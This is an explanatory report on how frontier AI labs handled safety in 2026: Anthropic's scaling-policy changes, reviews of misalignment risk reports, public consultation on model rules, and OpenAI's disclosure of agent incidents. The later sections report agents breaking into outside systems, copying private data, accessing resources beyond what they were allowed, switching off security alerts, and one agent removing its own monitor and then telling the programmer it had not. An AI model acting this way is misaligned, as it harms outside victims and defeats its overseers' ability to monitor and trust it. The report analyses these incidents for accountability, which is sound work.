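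This may be the strongest of the three arguments. Anthropic could have kept the wording of its promise and quietly defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet. The company says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Weakening the promise openly is better than doing so covertly, since outsiders can at least see what has changed.

### What the change did to the promise's value

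The most serious objection is that a promise to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company, because otherwise the company would stop anyway. If it can rewrite the promise as that point approaches, employees, rivals and governments should have given the promise little weight from the start. Some people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether the promise was about to require a pause. Anthropic says it acted before it reached the higher levels, and the threshold it was struggling to rule out in February first required a written case about misalignment. But it also says it might have been impossible to put the safeguards for those levels in place alone, so it clearly expected the promise to conflict with its plans. It is fair to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise for that reason.

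Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made this objection in October in a long list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces with Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also criticised the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second document that Anthropic uses to meet legal requirements such as California's. He called it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it contained nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. If he is right, the separation matters because California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, and Anthropic has put its more demanding promises in a document it describes as voluntary. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

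The claim that Anthropic gave its rivals permission to weaken their own promises is only partly true. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic wasn't the first to weaken its promises. But Anthropic says its example in 2023 led other labs to adopt frameworks, and its example can probably also lead them to weaken those frameworks.

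The new appendix could in principle encourage rivals to be careful. In the two-company game at the start, labs that meet repeatedly can keep each other careful if each can see what the other does, and Anthropic has in effect offered to be careful if everyone else is. But someone has to go first. If every lab adopted the same appendix, they could all race without breaking a promise, because each could correctly say that the others weren't being careful. They could also all be careful, and Anthropic would make that more likely by publishing the kind of evidence about its own models that it wants to see from its rivals.

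### The limits it kept for the Pentagon

In the same weeks, Anthropic refused to relax a different set of rules. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later listed this clash among the choices that were expensive for Anthropic and good for safety, along with delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of these choices for other reasons.

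Anthropic's conduct in the Pentagon dispute is hard to reconcile with the argument that a lone pause achieves nothing. A rival can supply the military too, so Anthropic's usage limits may not prevent any surveillance or any weapon, yet it kept them. One explanation is that it sees the limits as a matter of what it is willing to take part in, whatever others do. Another is that keeping them required a smaller sacrifice than a long pause in training. Losing the government as a customer hurts, but Anthropic could still build the most advanced models and sell them to everyone else. A long pause would have threatened the position its whole strategy depends on.

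The two kinds of promise also differ in how easily others can check them. The Pentagon knew exactly which uses Anthropic had refused and would have noticed at once if the company had changed its mind. But Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

### What outside reviewers made of the risk reports

Version 3 relies heavily on risk reports, so their quality matters more than that of an ordinary company publication. Anthropic published its second in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the report's length as 186 pages and highlights what had changed since February. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its weapons classifiers, which meant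 that its earlier assessment of that danger had been too favourable. The disclosure was embarrassing because maintaining those classifiers is part of the first row of Anthropic's own plan, and it is decent evidence that the reports can reveal bad news.

The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines the company's argument about misalignment. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some of these claims were wrong.

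METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put much less trust in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

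Agreement on these grounds won't last, because each new model is more capable, which weakens any argument based on what models can't do. Evidence about what models are inclined to do has to replace that argument. Under Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry, a lab may rely on its models' limitations at first but needs stronger evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR argues that much of this stronger evidence is still missing. It had already criticised the reasoning and the alignment tests in its March 2026 review of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

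Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions, but an unused veto can still affect what reviewers choose to write.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would work as embedded evaluators and publish its results. The first of these, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November and dealt with AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning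 threshold by then.

Every remaining promise to delay depends on AI's ability to automate research, so disagreement about that ability has practical consequences. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing a method for faster AI research could intensify the race. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it.

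## Asking the public how AI models should behave

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have been asking members of the public for their views on questions such as how a chatbot should talk about politics or religion. People can answer these questions without the confidential evidence and specialist knowledge they would need to judge whether a model can automate AI research. Asking the public is the most direct form of inclusion, one of the four parts of responsible innovation. The companies have now collected answers from well over 100,000 people, but outsiders can identify resulting changes to a model or its rules only from the small early exercises, which had about 1,000 people each.

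### The 2023 experiment with Claude

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. An AI judge picks which of two answers better fits one of the principles, and its choices serve as a reward signal in training. Anthropic's staff wrote the version in use in 2023, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, tried replacing it with a list from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes this attempt.

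A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its tools didn't track it. The researchers also excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out the people who knew least about generative AI, even though it may affect them too.

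Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

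Software then sorted the participants into groups by how similarly they had voted. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second that agrees. The table shows how this works with invented votes from a group of 800 people and a group of 200.

| Statement | Group A agrees (of 800) | Group B agrees (of 200) | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
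| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit uncertainty | 688 (86%) | 172 (86%) | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |
| Never swear | 784 (98%) | 96 (48%) | 88% | 0.98 × 0.48 = 0.47 |
| Always defend free speech | 520 (65%) | 20 (10%) | 54% | 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.07 |

In a simple majority vote, all three statements would pass, and the one about swearing would come first. Under group-aware consensus, the statement about uncertainty wins because both groups like it, and the statement with a bare majority scores close to zero because group B dislikes it.

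The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the first statement in the table would have been included. They merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, calls the process more democratic than leaving the choice to a company, but says it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method was meant to prevent majority rule, and it does protect a large group that votes together, but it protects a small minority much less. Suppose 50 people in the invented example reject a statement that everyone else supports. Even if all 50 are in group B, 75% of that group still agrees, and the statement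 passes with a score of 0.75. If the 50 were the only wheelchair users among the thousand, the public constitution could contain a rule about disability that all of them opposed.

About half the ideas in the participants' constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The participants' version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's described bad behaviour to avoid.

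### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. The two models were equally good at language and maths. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, which checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The difference in bias was comparatively large for disability.

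Human raters saw little difference between the two models. They compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The models scored about the same on helpfulness. On harmlessness they were 22 points apart, which means raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it isn't clear which model the raters thought was safer.

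The models differed more on contentious questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public's model more often declined to give political opinions, so its answers to opinion polls matched those of Americans less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. That makes sense if the sample of Americans who wrote its rules wanted an impartial assistant rather than one that shared their opinions.

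Participants agreed to a surprising extent, and Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that public input could get past partisan divides. The agreement may partly reflect how general the statements were. Almost everyone wants an AI to be honest and helpful, but people start to disagree when an honest answer would hurt someone. The researchers left such conflicts for the model to resolve, and they had no direct way to measure whether it followed its constitution.

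When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a single principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution rather than replacing that constitution with the public one.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey on model behaviour

OpenAI began in May 2023 by launching a programme that gave ten outside teams about $100,000 each to experiment with "democratic inputs to AI". According to Silicon Republic, the programme led to a Collective Alignment team, which was announced in January 2024 to gather and act on public views about how the company's models behave.

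OpenAI's rules for its models are in a document called the Model Spec. By February 2025 the company had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the rules (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) described a fuller attempt with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, so the sample excluded most of the world's population.

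Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it measures agreement on which of two answers is better, guessing at random would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had learned from human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons that have little to do with the Model Spec. Still, the method was good at finding disagreements, which clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

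OpenAI had a researcher and, separately, a reasoning model read the responses and turn the disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the reasoning model missed. But a researcher can't read everything if the number of participants grows from a thousand to a million.

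The proposals then went to an internal review, where OpenAI weighed them against its safety policy, its product plans and what was practical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it had three main outcomes:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
| --- | --- |
| Clearer wording on political content | Adopted |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused |
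| Erotica for adults | Deferred |

The refusal is easy to defend because OpenAI's reviewers considered a risk that participants could not see when judging one conversation at a time. A persuasive political message that seems harmless in one chat could be dangerous if a campaign sends a different version to each of ten million voters.

About seven weeks after the deferral, Altman announced the plan to allow what had been deferred. ChatGPT's managers were also worried about competition at the time, so an outsider can't tell how much the thousand participants mattered compared with the hundreds of millions of customers.

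OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It did continue the research with a dataset called CoVal ("crowd-originated, values-aware preferences and rubrics"), which it describes in *Public input on model behavior*. Participants ranked answers and also rated possible features of an answer from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). They could add their own features too. The ratings show how much people care about each feature, which a ranking or an "agree" vote can't.

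Anthropic's newer projects are much larger, but less directly connected to the rules for how its models behave. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of the company's users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI over one week in December 2025. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses findings from its research on how AI affects people to change Claude's behaviour, but it doesn't name a particular change.

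### Informing, consulting and sharing power

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", an essay on how US cities involved poor residents in planning. She ranked eight forms of participation, the rungs of the ladder, by how much power they gave people. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are attempts to win people over or fix their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), residents can learn about a plan and give their views, but officials still decide. People share power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

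A system card informs the public. OpenAI's 2025 survey was a consultation, since the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept. The 2023 experiment gave participants more power in one respect. Once the researchers had settled on their method, the participants' votes determined which principles the model learned, even if Anthropic's staff would have chosen others. But this was only a research model. For Claude itself, the experiment was still a consultation, and Anthropic decided that one principle was worth adding.

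Giving the public more control isn't always better. If participants in OpenAI's survey had made the final decision, ChatGPT might now write tailored political messages. No one elected those participants, so it's not obvious that they had more right than OpenAI's staff to decide for other ChatGPT users. A company can take both problems seriously and still give up some control. For example, it could promise in advance to adopt any proposal that wins broad support unless it publishes a specific safety reason not to.

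Customers can have more influence than survey participants, even without a formal process, because they can cancel their subscriptions. Users who protested against the removal of GPT-4o got it back within about a day, and no survey participant has had a company's decision reversed that quickly.

### Why companies rarely ask people who aren't customers

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared what official guidance recommends with what AI developers do. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders as a way to give affected people more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who build AI systems commercially and interviewed ten of them.

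Only 11% of those surveyed said they involved outsiders partly to give affected people a say. The most common reason, at 58%, was to understand stakeholders' needs, and the interviews suggest that this usually meant finding out what customers would buy. While 28% said that their system affected the general public, only 4%, or about five respondents, had involved the public in its development. Similarly, 32% said that their system affected people who weren't users, but 11% had involved such people. The researchers found no significant sign that developers were more likely to involve a group if their system affected it.

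Outsiders also had limited influence because companies usually consulted them through prototype and usability tests, after deciding what to build. None of the ten interviewees had worked on a system whose purpose the company had chosen with users or other affected people.

Eight of the ten said commercial interests could conflict with what they learned from stakeholders. One, who had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, said management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Others said colleagues avoided asking because they might not like the answer.

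These developers worked in many industries, and most were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The results are therefore weak evidence about any particular frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly do more than most to ask the public, but they face the same incentives. A survey about a chatbot's manner can improve the product and is unlikely to lead to an expensive change, while asking whether to release the product at all would be much riskier for the company.

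### Whether anyone has asked about pace

In an independent poll in September 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both parties thought it was too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). The poll covered 2,140 people and has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so there is little doubt about the overall result. About eight in ten also said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Slightly fewer than half of those polled considered competition with China very or extremely important.

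Anthropic has come closest to asking the public about the pace of AI development. It commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and published the results the following June (Anthropic 2026). Respondents could choose up to three answers to a question about what would best ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest. The most common choice was making companies legally liable for harm (47%), followed by putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Slowing development for the sake of safety got 27%.

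The 27% is compatible with AP-NORC's 64%, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still consider liability, safety and an independent watchdog more useful than a slowdown. Anthropic's survey doesn't show that 73% of Americans are happy with the pace, nor does AP-NORC's show that 64% want labs to stop training models. Neither survey asked people to weigh a delay against what they might lose by it. In Anthropic's survey, 48% named curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and some of them might accept more risk to get a cure sooner.

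People may also have very different futures in mind when they answer. In August 2026 Anthropic put similar questions to its own staff and to the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers. The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to a Korean summary, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). When the pollster repeated the questions with another sample of the public in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%.

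This comparison measures people's expectations, not their preferences, but it matters for any consultation on how fast AI should develop. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, although they expect much less from it than the people building it do. If the staff are right, the public is underestimating how much a decision about speed would affect them. Better information could change their views in either direction. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, which might make them more cautious. But Anthropic's earlier survey found that people who used AI every day, both at work and at home, were less likely than others to want a slowdown.

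Anthropic responded to its 2025 survey by pointing to its policy proposals, which include mandatory safety tests and giving governments the power to block dangerous models. It didn't say the results would affect its own schedule. Neither the 2023 experiment nor OpenAI's 2025 survey asked about schedules. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method didn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and worried that the method might distract from the need for public input into those decisions.

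Asking the public is difficult because much of the evidence about a model's risks is confidential, a lab's rivals would learn about its plans, and Americans are a small share of the people a release affects. A ten-minute poll would also be a poor basis for the decision. However, governments have long used citizens' juries for difficult questions, giving a small group of ordinary people time to hear from experts and argue with each other. A lab could show such a group two plans for a model it has already announced, explain which safety tests each plan would leave time for and what customers would lose by waiting, and publish the group's choice alongside the lab's own.

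## What OpenAI disclosed about its agents' break-ins, and when

In 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing its agents, they repeatedly broke into other organisations' computer systems, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The victims could sometimes tell that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had full records of what its agents had done, so it largely controlled how much everyone else learned and when.

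The table lists the main incidents in order, with Australian dates for the Medicare breach.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI told those affected | When the public heard, and from whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts on a German software wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September, according to staff | Not known | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
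| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, from the Australian government |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
| 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosures page | Mostly May and June; the latest on 6 October | Mostly months later | Not known | By 16 October, from OpenAI |
| An agent switched off security alerts | 3 October | By 20 October | No outside victim reported | 20 October, from OpenAI |
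| An agent removed its own monitor | 6 October | By 20 October | No outside victim reported | 20 October, from OpenAI |

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Some agents got stuck and looked for the answers on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of servers there and copied some private data.

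Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate their own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

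OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but it should have known much sooner. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and tightened the controls, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

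OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. The company calls the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Faster disclosure could have done little for Hugging Face, which needed OpenAI to notice what its agents were doing and stop them.

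The public got the details in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that in the first week other AI executives demanded more information, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions, saying the company was still investigating. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short list. By the next day OpenAI had disclosed that the agents also used accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). The technical report came out on 26 August, along with an independent one by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Five weeks is a reasonable time to reconstruct something this complicated, and OpenAI didn't make Hugging Face wait for the result.

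Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he also called for the details to be released so that others in the industry could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences.

### The Medicare portal

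Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website before the company announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked this agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

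Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of "billions" of past runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

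The delay was 83 days in total. For the first 54 or so, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. For at least 29 more it knew and didn't tell the agency. (Some reports give 84 days, because they count from the US date of the breach, 18 June.)

The government was also slow to respond. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The public heard by 24 September. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to, so they, like the company, wanted to control the timing.

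Still, a public tip-off address was a poor choice, because OpenAI could have phoned someone in the government. Bot Mutiny also reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman directly (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

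OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to appear before a parliamentary committee in October, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

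### The wiki and the new disclosure rules

OpenAI might never have disclosed a third incident if outsiders hadn't found it. From mid-May its agents had been posting on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 of these posts, after rebuilding deleted pages from the site's edit history (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Within days, researchers had found at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, 2026).

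OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). That is a bad reason not to tell people whose website has filled up with an AI's messages, though it would be a decent reason to leave the case out of a research paper, since a second example of the same fault may teach researchers little. Outsiders also need to know how often a fault occurs, which they can't work out if the company reports only the first example of each kind.

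On 16 September, OpenAI published the disclosure rules it had promised, along with six more cases. Any employee can now flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees who think a case should be disclosed can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

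The timetable is slowest for the people who most need to know. A case like the Medicare breach would have no deadline, while a case where an agent merely hid its own mistakes might be public within six business days. These targets are for publication, and a separate deadline for privately telling victims would have helped Services Australia more.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including who receives the reports, whether an incident must have caused harm to count, and how the rules are enforced. OpenAI's system is broader than the European Union's code of practice because it reports to the public and covers incidents that did no obvious harm. Under the EU code, reports go to authorities, and a case like the wiki incident, with no clear security breach or measurable damage,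 doesn't clearly fit any category, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But nobody outside OpenAI can enforce its system or tell which flagged cases it decided not to publish.

By 16 October OpenAI's disclosures page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four most recently disclosed all dated from June, and that OpenAI didn't discover three of them until August or September. In one, which OpenAI marked as critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after deciding that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI didn't name the government website, possibly as a courtesy to the agency, so citizens of the country concerned can't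 identify the breach and ask their government about it.

OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October, both from that month. One agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off, and said it had no satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI published the two cases 12 and 10 business days after they happened, much faster than any case from the summer except the Hugging Face one. They were also easier to publish, since they took place inside OpenAI and there was no victim to consult.

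### Reasons to wait

Companies have some good reasons to delay a public announcement. An early account may be wrong, and correcting it can confuse people or frighten them needlessly. Publishing a security flaw before someone has fixed it also helps criminals. These are much weaker reasons to delay a private message to the victim.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's delay also prolonged the danger. Services Australia didn't start checking and fixing the flaw until mid-September, so the flaw was probably open to anyone who found it throughout the month OpenAI spent preparing its detailed account. OpenAI had handled a similar problem much better that summer. When its responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over the internal system, which ran on another company's software, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. It could have sent Services Australia a similar short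 warning in August and provided the details later.

The other reason for delay is legal risk, which companies rarely give as their motive. TNW reports that 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it. A company in that position has an interest in letting its lawyers review everything first, because a hasty admission could be expensive. OpenAI's rules let it delay publication to meet security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations. Some of those obligations are real, such as a police request to keep quiet, but the wording is broad enough for a cautious lawyer to delay almost any disclosure. If the company delays to avoid a lawsuit, it benefits while the victim bears the risk.

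### Anthropic's break-ins and what outsiders can check

Anthropic, too, said its models had hacked outside companies, in three cases during testing. It attributed all three to a mistake by Irregular, a contractor, which had left the models with internet access (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was developing new standards for testing AI models safely.

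OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. In later reports, both companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks so hard that the models cheated, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. A contractor's mistake can explain how a model got online, but a model that kept to its task wouldn't then have hacked anyone.

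Outsiders could compare OpenAI's account of the July attack with the one Hugging Face published. The Australians had no second account of what the agent did at the portal, and OpenAI's finding of "no evidence" that the agent reached personal information is only as reliable as the records OpenAI searched. Services Australia could test the flaw itself, but it would need those records, or good logs of its own, to check everything the agent took.

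### Candour or poor control

OpenAI disclosed a long list of cases, including several embarrassing ones and some that happened entirely inside the company, which outsiders would probably never have found. But this openness came late. Hugging Face had already announced the July attack when OpenAI admitted its part, and the disclosure rules came after the wiki was exposed.

The evidence of poor control is stronger, and much of it comes from OpenAI itself. The company missed warnings in May, June and July, and found most of the 19 cases months after they happened. Chen told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than OpenAI expected, but that the company also had internal problems it could fix. Many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. In July, an Australian researcher quoted by Scimex (2026) warned that institutions must not use "The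 AI went rogue" to avoid responsibility. Blaming the agents would be especially unconvincing because OpenAI chose to run them with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers' models.

The number of cases is a poor measure of either quality. If one lab has 20 incidents a year and finds and publishes them all, while another has 100 but finds and publishes only 10, the safer lab appears to have twice as many. Punishing OpenAI for the number of cases it disclosed would discourage other labs from looking for their own.

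The time a company takes to find its incidents is more informative, and OpenAI seems to have improved. It took months to find most of the summer's cases, but at most 17 days to find the two it described on 20 October. Some of the improvement is probably real, because OpenAI has extended its monitoring since July and paused some training while it tightened security. But recent figures look better than they should, because the incidents that take longest to find aren't on the list yet. If an agent had broken into a website on 6 October and OpenAI had taken as long to notice as it did with Medicare, it would have found the case on 29 November, more than six weeks after its list reached 19.

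## OpenAI's Astra models, from halted training to release

In August 2026, while OpenAI was still working out how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it realised that its next model, Astra, might be far better at hacking than anything it had released. It slowed its work on Astra, released the model within a month, and then cancelled the next version. Few decisions by a lab to slow down are so fully documented in public.

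| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability; paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
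| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with paying users to follow within days |
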